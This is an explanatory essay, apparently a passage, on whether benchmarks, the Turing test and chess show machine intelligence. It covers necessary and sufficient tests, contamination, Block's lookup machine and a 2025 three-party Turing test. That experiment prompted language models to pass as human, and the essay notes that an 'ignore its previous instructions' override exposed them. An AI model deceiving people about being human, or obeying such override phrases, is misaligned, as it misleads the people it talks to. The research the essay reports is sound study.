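# Do Benchmarks Show That a Machine Is Intelligent? Necessary and Sufficient Tests, and the Definition of AGI as Replacing Human Workers

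## What it means for a test to be necessary or sufficient

Since the early years of computing, researchers have tested machines for intelligence with conversation, chess, school exams, visual puzzles and, lately, paid office work. Machines have come to do well at many of these tests, but the results rarely settle whether a machine is intelligent, because one side takes a pass as proof and the other replies that the test never required intelligence. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that artificial general intelligence had arrived. The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), pointed out that Huang had named no definition, test or threshold. Whether any test result could support such a claim depends on the kind of test and on what the speaker means by "intelligence".

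Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine with the breadth of human cognitive ability. Ben Goertzel, who did most to spread the term, recounts its origin in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book about broadly capable AI, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested “artificial general intelligence.” Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the term caught on among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess.

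Goertzel learned only later that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the same term in 1997, in a paper on future weapons called *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do almost any work in industry or war that would otherwise need a human mind. They need not be conscious, as long as they can "replace human brains in tasks" such as running a factory or flying an aeroplane. Business leaders have since co-opted the term and its meaning has slipped, according to *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026), but the idea of replacing workers was already in Gubrud's definition, the earliest known.

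Most modern claims about machine ability rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems with each other and with people. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. People now use benchmarks to announce AGI, although researchers originally built them to replace broad claims about general intelligence with narrow, checkable ones (*The Benchmarking Epistemology*, 2025).

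### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Nobody wins a lottery without a ticket, so having a ticket is a necessary condition for winning. It is not a sufficient condition, since most people with tickets lose. *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions* (Swartz, 1997) uses this example and adds that winning is sufficient for having a ticket, because every winner had one, but not necessary, because losers had tickets too. In general, if A is necessary for B, then B is sufficient for A.

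A test is necessary for intelligence if every intelligent system passes it, so a machine that fails is not intelligent. A test is sufficient if only intelligent systems pass it, so a machine that passes is intelligent. Adding two-digit numbers might be a necessary test for any machine with the breadth of an educated adult, but it isn't sufficient, because a pocket calculator passes it. Suppose only an intelligent system could write a good original novel. Writing one would then be a sufficient test but not a necessary one, because most intelligent people would fail it. A spelling contest is neither necessary nor sufficient, because many intelligent people do badly and dictionary software wins.

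It is hard to show that a real test is either necessary or sufficient. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) calls benchmark performance "probably necessary but insufficient evidence" for AGI. The "probably" matters because an intelligent candidate can fail a test for reasons unrelated to intelligence. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) gives the example of an English vocabulary test for a child who grew up speaking Spanish. Similarly, Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed require a particular output format, which can itself be difficult for a model.

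Many necessary tests do not automatically add up to a sufficient one either. Swartz tells of a textbook author who listed five conditions for hearing music from a Walkman, including good batteries and plugged-in earphones, and said that together they were sufficient. Swartz's students kept finding more, such as that the listener must not be deaf and the tape must not be at its end. Anyone who proposes a set of tests for general intelligence faces the same problem, and people understand intelligence less well than they understand a Walkman.

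### Inferring intelligence from success

The most common mistake in reading test results is affirming the consequent. In this case, it means arguing that because an intelligent machine would pass a test, a machine that passed must be intelligent. This does not follow, because an unintelligent machine might also pass, just as a street can be wet without rain if the council has washed it. The premise that any intelligent machine would pass only lets us conclude that a machine that fails is not intelligent.

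Roitblat's central argument against benchmarks is that a success doesn't show what produced it. We can't tell from missing cookies who took them, or from a passed exam whether the candidate knew the subject or had seen the answer key. It is easy to confuse "intelligence would produce this success" with "only intelligence would produce it" because they sound so similar. The first statement supports treating the test as necessary for intelligence, but a claim that AGI has arrived needs the second, which would make the test sufficient.

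The logic is sound, but Roitblat goes too far in concluding that benchmarks are "of no value" for inferring the cause of a correct answer. If only one child was at home, the empty jar is fairly good evidence about who emptied it. Doctors and detectives routinely reason from effects to causes, and they are often right because they ask how likely the other explanations are. We should interpret test results the same way.

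### A pass as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the exact form. Write *I* for "the system is intelligent". The probability of *I* after a pass is

$$P(I \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid I)\,P(I)}{P(\text{pass} \mid I)\,P(I) + P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } I)\,P(\text{not } I)}$$

If 100 of 1,000 systems are intelligent, the prior probability that a randomly chosen system is intelligent is 10%. If 95% of the intelligent systems and 5% of the others pass a test, then 95 intelligent systems and 45 others pass. About 68% of the 140 systems that pass are therefore intelligent, compared with 5 of the 860 that fail, or about 0.6%.

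Suppose the answers then leak, and 540 of the unintelligent systems, or 60%, pass. The 95 intelligent systems that pass are now only about 15% of all that do. A pass has become much weaker evidence of intelligence because more unintelligent systems can get one, even though the intelligent systems and their scores have not changed.

| Intelligent systems that pass | Others that pass | Probability of intelligence after a pass | After a fail |
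|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 95% | 60% | 15% | 1.4% |
| 100% (a necessary test) | 60% | 16% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% (a sufficient test) | 100% | 5.3% |

The bottom two rows are the all-or-nothing conditions, which are the extreme cases of the same calculation. The leak also weakens the evidence from a fail surprisingly little, since a fail still lowers the probability to 1.4%. A test with leaked answers can therefore still rule machines out, even when a pass is no longer good evidence of intelligence.

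The conclusion also depends heavily on the prior. With the original rates of 95% and 5%, someone who began at 1% ends at about 16%, while someone who began at 50% ends at 95%. Both can accept the same score and reason correctly, yet still disagree. More tests would bring their estimates closer, but only if the tests' errors are independent. Two independent passes would raise the 10% prior to about 98%. But if leaked answers explain the first pass, they may well explain the second too, in which case the second adds little evidence.

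All these rates are invented, because nobody has a set of machines already known to be intelligent or unintelligent on which to measure the real ones. Researchers can still find out what raises or lowers the real rates.

### Leaks, ceilings and software

Contamination, the real-world counterpart of the leaked answers, is the presence of test items, or close relatives of them, in a model's training data. It can happen without anyone cheating, and it is hard to remove because the usual filters look for matching text and can miss rewordings. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the later-stage training data of Olmo 3, a language model, for items with the same content as benchmark questions but different wording. They then trained models on such rewordings. Scores rose even on questions from the same benchmark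 that had been held out of training, but not on related benchmarks. The models had therefore learned more than the individual answers, but much less than the general skill the benchmark is meant to detect.

A model can also fail a test because of its harness, the software that controls its memory, tools and prompts. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming ability, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a much wider gap, in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A reader who saw only the lower score would have blamed the model for a fault in the connection. In the experiments that paper reports, whether a better harness raised or lowered the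 score depended on the model. A low score therefore counts against a model only if someone has made a fair attempt to get a high one.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest observed on the test. Reaching human level is not enough, because models at or above that level may still differ measurably. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 widely used benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29.

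MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, is a familiar example of saturation. Several leading models have scored above 90%, and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 published no MMLU score, as *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes. A saturated test can still serve as a coarse filter, which is what a necessary test is for, but saturation does not mean that the models have mastered the underlying subject.

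### Does the test measure the right thing?

A benchmark could have no leaks, scores well below its ceiling and an excellent harness, and still measure something other than intelligence. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers also measure things they cannot see, such as personality. Bean and colleagues reviewed articles that introduced benchmarks and found that only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity. Of the articles that defined what they were measuring, nearly half used a contested definition.

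If a new test's scores agree with those of older tests, the tests have something in common, but it might only be that they all reflect the size of the models and the amount of their training data. *Position* (2025), an argument against giving human tests to AI systems, describes a hypothetical "IntelliBench" whose makers point to this kind of agreement with other intelligence benchmarks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found some support for the concern about size. The study analysed results from a public leaderboard with the statistical method that psychologists use to extract a common factor from human test scores, and the dominant factor appeared to be a stand-in for model size.

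A benchmark score may measure an ability fairly well but be a poor predictor of how the system will do in a particular office. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that evidence for one does not establish the other.

The tests discussed so far have been indicators of something else. A test can also be a definition, in which case passing it is what the word means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of a Cockney, who by tradition is anyone born within the sound of Bow Bells. Being born there is both necessary and sufficient for being a Cockney, so a person's birthplace settles the question without Bayes' rule. Some psychologists have treated intelligence the same way, as whatever IQ tests test.

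A definition cannot be wrong in the way a misleading indicator is, but it can still be a bad definition. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, borrows a standard from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who judged such definitions by whether they are satisfactory, and more so than their rivals. A definition should stay reasonably close to ordinary usage, be exact, be simple, and help scientists find general laws. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but nowhere near ordinary usage.

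Much of the bad temper in disputes over AI tests comes from confusing definitions of intelligence with indicators of it. When a machine passes a test and critics ask for a harder one, they can look as if they are moving the goalposts. They are if they offered the old test as a definition, but if they offered it as an indicator and the machine passed in a way they did not foresee, they are correcting their estimate of how reliable the test was.

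### Four things the word may name

An indicator has to indicate something, and people who argue about machine intelligence often have different things in mind.

Some mean behaviour: the range of tasks that a system does well, however it does them. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind took this view when they graded AI systems by what they can do, leaving aside how they do it. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, put it into a formula. If $f_M(t)$ is the score of model *M* on task *t*, between 0 and 1, then the model's generality is its average score over a whole environment of tasks *Q*:

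$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

On this reading, a broad enough test comes close to a definition. The difficulty is then deciding which tasks belong in *Q* and how much each one counts. An average score also doesn't show which tasks a system fails, so a system that fails only the hardest tasks can score the same as one that fails only trivial ones.

Others use "intelligence" to mean the process behind the behaviour, a hidden capacity that explains why a system succeeds. For them a test can only be an indicator, and Roitblat's objection fully applies. Dhar and colleagues would drop this meaning. They observe that users of LMArena, a site where people vote on models' answers, do not always prefer the models that do better on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. That seems like weak evidence, because more intelligent people are not always more popular either. A hidden capacity would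 be worth believing in if it predicted success on tasks nobody has yet thought to set.

A third meaning is efficiency of learning. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, measures intelligence by how little experience a system needs to learn a new skill. A developer can get a high score by giving a system enough data and practice, so on this view the score means little unless we know how much of each the system had. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet.

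Finally, there is economic usefulness. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically ...", and the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which measures AI by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Economic usefulness is a kind of behaviour, with the labour market determining *Q*. Oddly, this means a machine's standing could change because people will pay for different things, even if the machine itself did not change.

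A system can have some of the four without the others. A program with a stored answer to every query that a tax office receives would behave well there and save a lot in wages, but it would not reason or learn. A bright ten-year-old learns quickly but would be of no use to the tax office. A month's trial at the counter would show almost conclusively which of them could do the job, but anyone who used the result to judge which was the better learner would wrongly choose the program.

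## The Turing test and the machine that looks up its answers

The best-known test of machine intelligence is a typed conversation. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them written questions and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. In what people now call the Turing test, the interrogator questions a machine and a person and has to pick out the person.

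The interrogator may ask about anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the witness declines), a chess problem, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness takes about thirty seconds over the sum and answers 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing explains later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because accuracy would give it away. To play well, a machine therefore has to hide some of the things it does better than people, which is an odd requirement for a test of intelligence.

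Turing saw that a machine might think and still fail his test. A man pretending to be a computer would fail at once because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate, but nobody would conclude that he couldn't think. Likewise, a machine might fail because it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". Turing called this objection very strong and answered only that if a machine does play the game well, "we need not be troubled by this objection". So he offered the test as sufficient for thinking but conceded that it was not necessary. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, and McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, both read him this way.

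To explain why conversation should be enough, Turing pointed to the oral exam, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined examining a machine that had written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether a spring day would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests a winter's day, which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Follow-up questions like these expose a machine with a small stock of prepared answers, but they might not expose one with a big enough stock.

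### Definition or evidence

James Moor (1976), in *An analysis of the turing test*, proposed that passing the test is evidence of intelligence, whereas many philosophers have taken Turing to be defining intelligence as the ability to pass. We can't observe other people's thinking directly, but we believe they think because that is part of our best theory of why they act as they do. Moor saw no reason why we couldn't learn about a computer's thinking in the same way. Such evidence can be overturned, for instance if a computer does well in one imitation game and then poorly in several more.

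Turing did not want to define thinking. In a 1952 BBC discussion, which Diane Proudfoot quotes in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, he said that if he had to, he could probably only call it "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". But Proudfoot also rejects Moor's reading. In a 1948 report, Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Proudfoot concludes that for Turing a machine is intelligent if it seems so to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game, much as an object is red if it looks red to normal people in normal light.

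That may be right about Turing, but it is hard to accept as an account of intelligence, because average interrogators learn. On that account, a program that fooled most people in 1970 and nobody in 2020 would have lost its intelligence without changing.

Moor's reading has its own problem, because it requires intelligence to explain the pass better than the alternatives do. Shieber recounts a 1978 reply to Moor in which Stalker argued that a better explanation is that the machine is just following a computational procedure. But this competes with intelligence as an explanation only if no computational procedure can amount to intelligence, which is the point in dispute.

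In John Searle's famous "Chinese room" argument, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols, producing replies that would pass for a Chinese speaker's. Searle concludes that following a program is never enough for understanding. Shieber dismisses the premise as an article of faith. In *Minds, Machines and Searle*, Harnad finds none of the many refutations convincing, but he thinks the issue depends on how far purely symbolic models of the mind can go, which is an empirical question.

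### Block's machine

Searle's argument, if it works, counts against every possible program. The philosopher Ned Block's argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) relies on a single, very stupid program.

Block begins by removing the weakest part of the test, the human judge, who may be gullible or prejudiced. In his version, intelligence is the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks. He then describes a machine that has this capacity in a test of fixed length, such as an hour. Only so many sentences can be typed in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, and a large, well-funded team could in principle list all those in which one party's contributions are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write down what one particular person, Block's Aunt Bertha, would say.

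The machine stores the list. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up. McDermott adds that the list would also need timings, since Aunt Bertha should take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

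This machine would respond sensibly to everything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares it to a man called Jones, who seems like a genius to anyone who doesn't know that he is playing two chess grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves against the other.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He rules out only some processes, such as looking everything up, and doesn't require the process to resemble a human one. Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours could still be intelligent, he argues, and denying it would be "crude human chauvinism".

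### The size of the table

Block made a rough estimate of how much the machine would have to store. The psychologist George Miller had put the number of grammatical twenty-word sentences at about $10^{30}$. Block supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that $10^{15}$ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation takes about 100 sentences. The number of conversations is then

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

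which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block also describes a more economical machine that stores a single reply to each thing the interrogator might say. If the interrogator types half of the 100 sentences, this cuts the number of conversations to $(10^{15})^{50} = 10^{750}$. That is an enormous saving and no practical help. Shieber calculates that the whole accessible universe could hold at most about $10^{200}$ bits of information, and that a better-founded limit from physics is about $10^{120}$.

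Shieber then turns the problem round and works out how long a conversation it would take to exhaust a table the size of the universe. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so there are about $2^n$ plausible texts of $n$ characters. A table with $S$ bits of storage therefore runs out at a length of about

$$n = \log_2 S$$

For $10^{200}$ bits, that is about 670 characters, or less than a minute of ordinary speech. Even if the universe's capacity were a thousand orders of magnitude larger than estimated, the limit would be around 4,000 characters, or less than five minutes of speech.

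LLaMa-3.1-405B, a language model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they take up about $6.5 \times 10^{12}$ bits. By the same formula, a complete table of that size could only cover conversations of up to 43 characters, or about eight words. LLaMa can hold much longer conversations, so it doesn't work the way Block's machine does.

This argument only rules out a table that covers every possible conversation. A much smaller one could hold the few that a judge happens to start, and a single pass can't show which sort of machine the judge was talking to. Shieber's answer is to repeat the test. Suppose judges draw $k$ conversations at random from all possible ones, and the machine responds sensibly in more than three-quarters of them. The probability that a machine able to handle fewer than half of all conversations would do this well is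 less than

$$e^{-k/16}$$

That is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations, and about 1 in $10^{27}$ for 1,000. The calculation is sound, but it relies on random sampling, whereas human judges ask common questions, such as how your day is going.

### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Block answered the problem of size by saying that his machine only has to be logically possible. The claim that intelligence *is* the capacity to converse sensibly is about a concept, so an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute it. Similarly, it would be wrong to define a forgery as a copy that experts can tell from the original, even if no forger had ever fooled an expert.

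Block also speculated that the machine might be physically possible if matter somewhere in the universe is infinitely divisible. Shieber replies that the limit on information holds no matter how finely matter can be divided. *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (Proudfoot, 2020) quotes Block as later conceding, in 1995, that the strings are "too vast to exist".

He could do so because the argument against the definition doesn't require the machine to exist. But by Bayes' rule, the machine weakens a pass as evidence only if it makes a false pass more likely, which requires that somebody might actually put one in front of a judge. Moor could therefore agree with everything Block says about the toaster and still take a pass on a rigorous test as a good reason to believe that a machine thinks.

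McDermott doubts that Block has refuted even the definition. Instead of having a team write the table, someone could in principle generate it automatically from a computer model of a human mind, by working out in advance how the model would respond to every possible input. If the model was intelligent, McDermott argues, we can't simply assume that the table version is not. The table isn't trivial, even though the program that looks up answers in it is. This argument weakens Block's claim that all the intelligence belongs to the programmers. Still, retrieving the result of a thought seems different from having the thought. Playing a recorded lecture doesn't involve thinking about its subject, although a recording, unlike the table, can't answer questions.

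A more practical worry for anyone who uses the test as evidence is that a program might pass it with simple tricks. Block discusses ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. It looks for keywords and turns them into questions, so a remark about your father might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" ELIZA needs almost no storage and understands nothing, but Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block suggests that a modest table combined with such tricks might do as well as most people. Experiments are needed to find out how often these tricks succeed.

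### French's seagulls

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French argues that an intelligent machine could fail the test. Unlike Block, French accepts that anything able to pass would be intelligent, but he objects that the test detects only one kind of intelligence.

He tells a story about a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flight and give up. Instead they agree to certify a machine as flying if they can't tell it from a seagull on radar. Bullets and soap bubbles fail this test, as they should, but so do helicopters, bats and hummingbirds, because the test only detects flight that resembles a Nordic seagull's.

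French thinks an interrogator in the Turing test could identify the machine by asking "subcognitive" questions, which reveal the unconscious associations that people build up over a lifetime. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". The interrogator could time a sample of people on such pairs the day before, give both witnesses the same task, and judge the one whose times were closer to the average to be the human. Or the interrogator could ask both to rate, from 0 to 10, "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal and "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. Most English speakers would think Flugblogs a terrible name for a cereal and Flugly a rather sweet name for a bear, but would need some effort to explain why.

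French argues that banning such questions wouldn't help, because innocent-looking ones depend on the same associations. "Rate dry leaves as hiding places" contains no invented words, but answering it relies on knowing that children hide in dry leaves, which no definition of them mentions. These associations also depend on our bodies. A person with eyes on their knees would have different associations with crawling, cycling and long trousers, and a patient interrogator could detect this, although nobody thinks that intelligence depends on where your eyes are.

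This is a convincing argument that passing the test is not necessary for intelligence. Turing had already conceded this, but French shows why no change to the rules is likely to fix the problem.

French also predicted, in *Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000), that no computer without our experience of the world could pass a rigorous Turing test. This prediction looks weaker. He had imagined programmers trying to enter the associations by hand, which would be hopeless. Language models instead learn patterns from huge amounts of text by people who have eaten cereal and hidden in leaves. Those patterns might or might not be close enough to human associations to get a model through a hundred questions about invented brand names, but it is now conceivable that a machine could acquire such associations without living a human life.

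### The 2025 experiment

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, have run a series of Turing tests on language models. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports a public online test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games with its best prompt, while real people passed in 66%. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each participant talked to either a person or a program for five minutes. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, real people 67% and ELIZA 22%.

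Turing's three-party game is harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person. In three-party tests of older language models, interrogators picked out the machine more than 90% of the time.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used the three-party design. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and then, to replicate the result, 158 workers from the online platform Prolific. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was human. Each participant played eight rounds. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

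The researchers instructed all the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them recent news and the rules of the game. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B also received a "persona" prompt to act as a nerdy, introverted nineteen-year-old who uses some slang, leaves off full stops, usually answers in fewer than five words and doesn't pretend to know much about the world. The researchers chose this prompt because it had done best in a preliminary study of five prompts and seven models. The baselines were ELIZA and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

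The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human. Guessing would give 50%.

| System | All games | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

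Jones and Bergen conclude that both models pass when they have the persona prompt, and that this is the first robust evidence of any system passing the original three-party test. They are right by the usual criterion, which is that interrogators can't reliably identify the human. ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators weren't simply guessing.

But a perfect imitation of a person would be judged human only half the time, and interrogators chose GPT-4.5 in 73% of games. This means they could tell the two witnesses apart quite well but labeled them wrongly. Anyone who reversed all their verdicts would have been right 73% of the time. GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from the actual people, and it fitted the interrogators' idea of a person better than they did.

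The results also make Turing's most-quoted number look easy to meet. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. People often treat this forecast as a pass mark. GPT-4.5 met it even without the persona, since interrogators were right in 64% of those games. Against ELIZA, a keyword program from the 1960s, interrogators were right 77% of the time, but Prolific workers were right only 73% of the time, within three points of Turing's figure.

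ELIZA and GPT-4o did about equally well, and this comparison is perhaps the most damaging to the view that the scores measure intelligence. GPT-4o can write code and explain tax law, and ELIZA can do neither. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. Similarly, the persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score without making the model any cleverer, and its instructions were, if anything, to seem less clever.

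Jones and Bergen reply that tricks of style can't be the whole explanation, because in every game the model had to appear more human than a real person. Their argument would be more persuasive if the conversations had been longer. In eight short messages, style may be most of what there is to compare, and linguistic style was the most common type of reason interrogators gave for their verdicts. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most successful strategies were to say something bizarre or to tell the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few interrogators tried them. None asked French's questions about cereal names. The experiment therefore doesn't settle French's prediction about a rigorous test, and it provides little evidence of how the model would do in an hour with a determined expert.

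The researchers call the Turing test a test of "humanlikeness" and not a direct test of intelligence. They think the result still matters because a system that can replace a person in a short conversation can deceive people and might take over work that consists of such conversations. They suggest longer games, expert interrogators and rewards for correct answers. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, has proposed a variant in which the judge gives the candidate work to do. The 2025 result was replicated once, in the second group of participants, but it doesn't automatically apply to newer models. When the AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence in September 2026, it listed "Prior GPT evidence" for Turing's game and gave no new result for Astra.

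## Chess and the Winograd schemas: tasks once thought to require intelligence

An open-ended conversation is hard to grade, so researchers have also looked for a single, well-defined task that only an intelligent machine could do. They sometimes call such a task "AI-complete", by analogy with the "NP-complete" problems of computer science. Mathematicians can prove that a fast method for any one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for thousands of others, because they know how to translate the others into it. Researchers who call a task AI-complete are claiming that doing it is sufficient for general intelligence, but nobody has a comparable proof for any task. They usually argue only that people seem to use their general intelligence to do it.

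That argument is probably strongest for language, because people can put almost any problem into words. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google calls language "AGI-complete". Playing chess and working out what a pronoun refers to are much narrower tasks, but serious researchers once thought each would require a thinking machine.

### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the early chess programs, called chess the intellectual game par excellence. Anyone who built a successful chess machine, they wrote, would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". Douglas Hofstadter went further in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He speculated that no program that could only play chess would ever beat everyone. A program that did, he suggested, would be generally intelligent, and it might turn down a game because it would rather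 talk about poetry (quoted in Ernest Davis, *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*).

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, but it could not hold a conversation.

Deep Blue chose most of its moves by search. It looked at the moves it could make, Kasparov's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on, at a rate of about 200 million positions a second. Even that is far too slow to examine everything. If each player has about 35 legal moves at every turn, then looking six moves ahead for each side means examining

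$$35^{12} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{18}$$

positions, which would take more than 500 years. Chess programs therefore skip lines that cannot affect the choice. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level, and it sees that another move would let the opponent take its queen for nothing. It doesn't need to examine the opponent's other replies to the second move, because one good reply is enough to reject it. If the program happens to look at the best moves first, this trick reduces the number of positions to about $2 \times 35^6$, or 3.7 billion, which would take 18 seconds. Real programs don't order the moves perfectly, but the saving is still enormous.

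The search has to stop somewhere, usually long before checkmate, so the program needs a way to judge the positions it reaches. It uses an evaluation function, which in its simplest form is a weighted sum:

$$E(p) = \sum_i w_i f_i(p)$$

Each $f_i(p)$ measures some feature of position $p$, such as how many more pawns one side has or how exposed its king is, and each weight $w_i$ reflects how much that feature matters. The program picks the move that leads to the best score, assuming the opponent also plays well. Deep Blue's designers built much of this chess knowledge into special-purpose chips. They also gave it an opening book, a store of good opening moves that grandmasters helped prepare. Deep Blue could therefore look up its next move in the opening, much as Block's machine looks up its replies in conversation.

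Deep Blue's ability was of little use outside chess, although searching through possibilities is useful for many other problems. Its evaluation function dealt with pawns and kings, and its opening book contained only chess openings. Its search relied on rules that specify every legal move, and on both players being able to see the whole board. This approach didn't work even for Go, whose rules are equally exact, because Go has far more legal moves and nobody knew how to write a good evaluation function for it. Davis, writing after an earlier version of Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov in 1996, noted that the machine couldn't even answer simple questions about chess, such as whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one, or what checkmate is.

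By then Hofstadter had changed his mind. "I used to think chess required thought", he told the New York Times in February 1996, in an article that The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He now believed that a machine could play chess without thinking deeply, as one can fly without flapping wings. Simon admitted in the same article that he had not expected brute force to let machines match people at chess. But he stood by his criterion and said he "would call what Deep Blue does thinking", because it also discarded useless moves, as people do.

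Drew McDermott, who had told his students the year before that computers were many years from challenging the best players, used the same comparison with flight to argue the opposite. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. He and Hofstadter disagreed about whether "thinking" means a particular process or what the process achieves, not about how the machine worked.

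McDermott agreed that Deep Blue was unintelligent, or at most "a little bit" intelligent, but he rejected the popular reason, that it searched blindly, because any explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent. If a grandmaster's skill comes from unconsciously comparing the board with 10,000 remembered positions, we call it insight, but the same comparisons would look mindless if we watched a computer make them. McDermott thought the better reason was Deep Blue's narrowness, since it could win a game of chess without being able to recognise a chess piece.

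This seems right. If we stop calling a machine intelligent once we find out how it works, no machine we understand could ever count as intelligent. Narrowness is a fairer objection because anyone can check it by giving the machine a different task.

### The trophy and the suitcase

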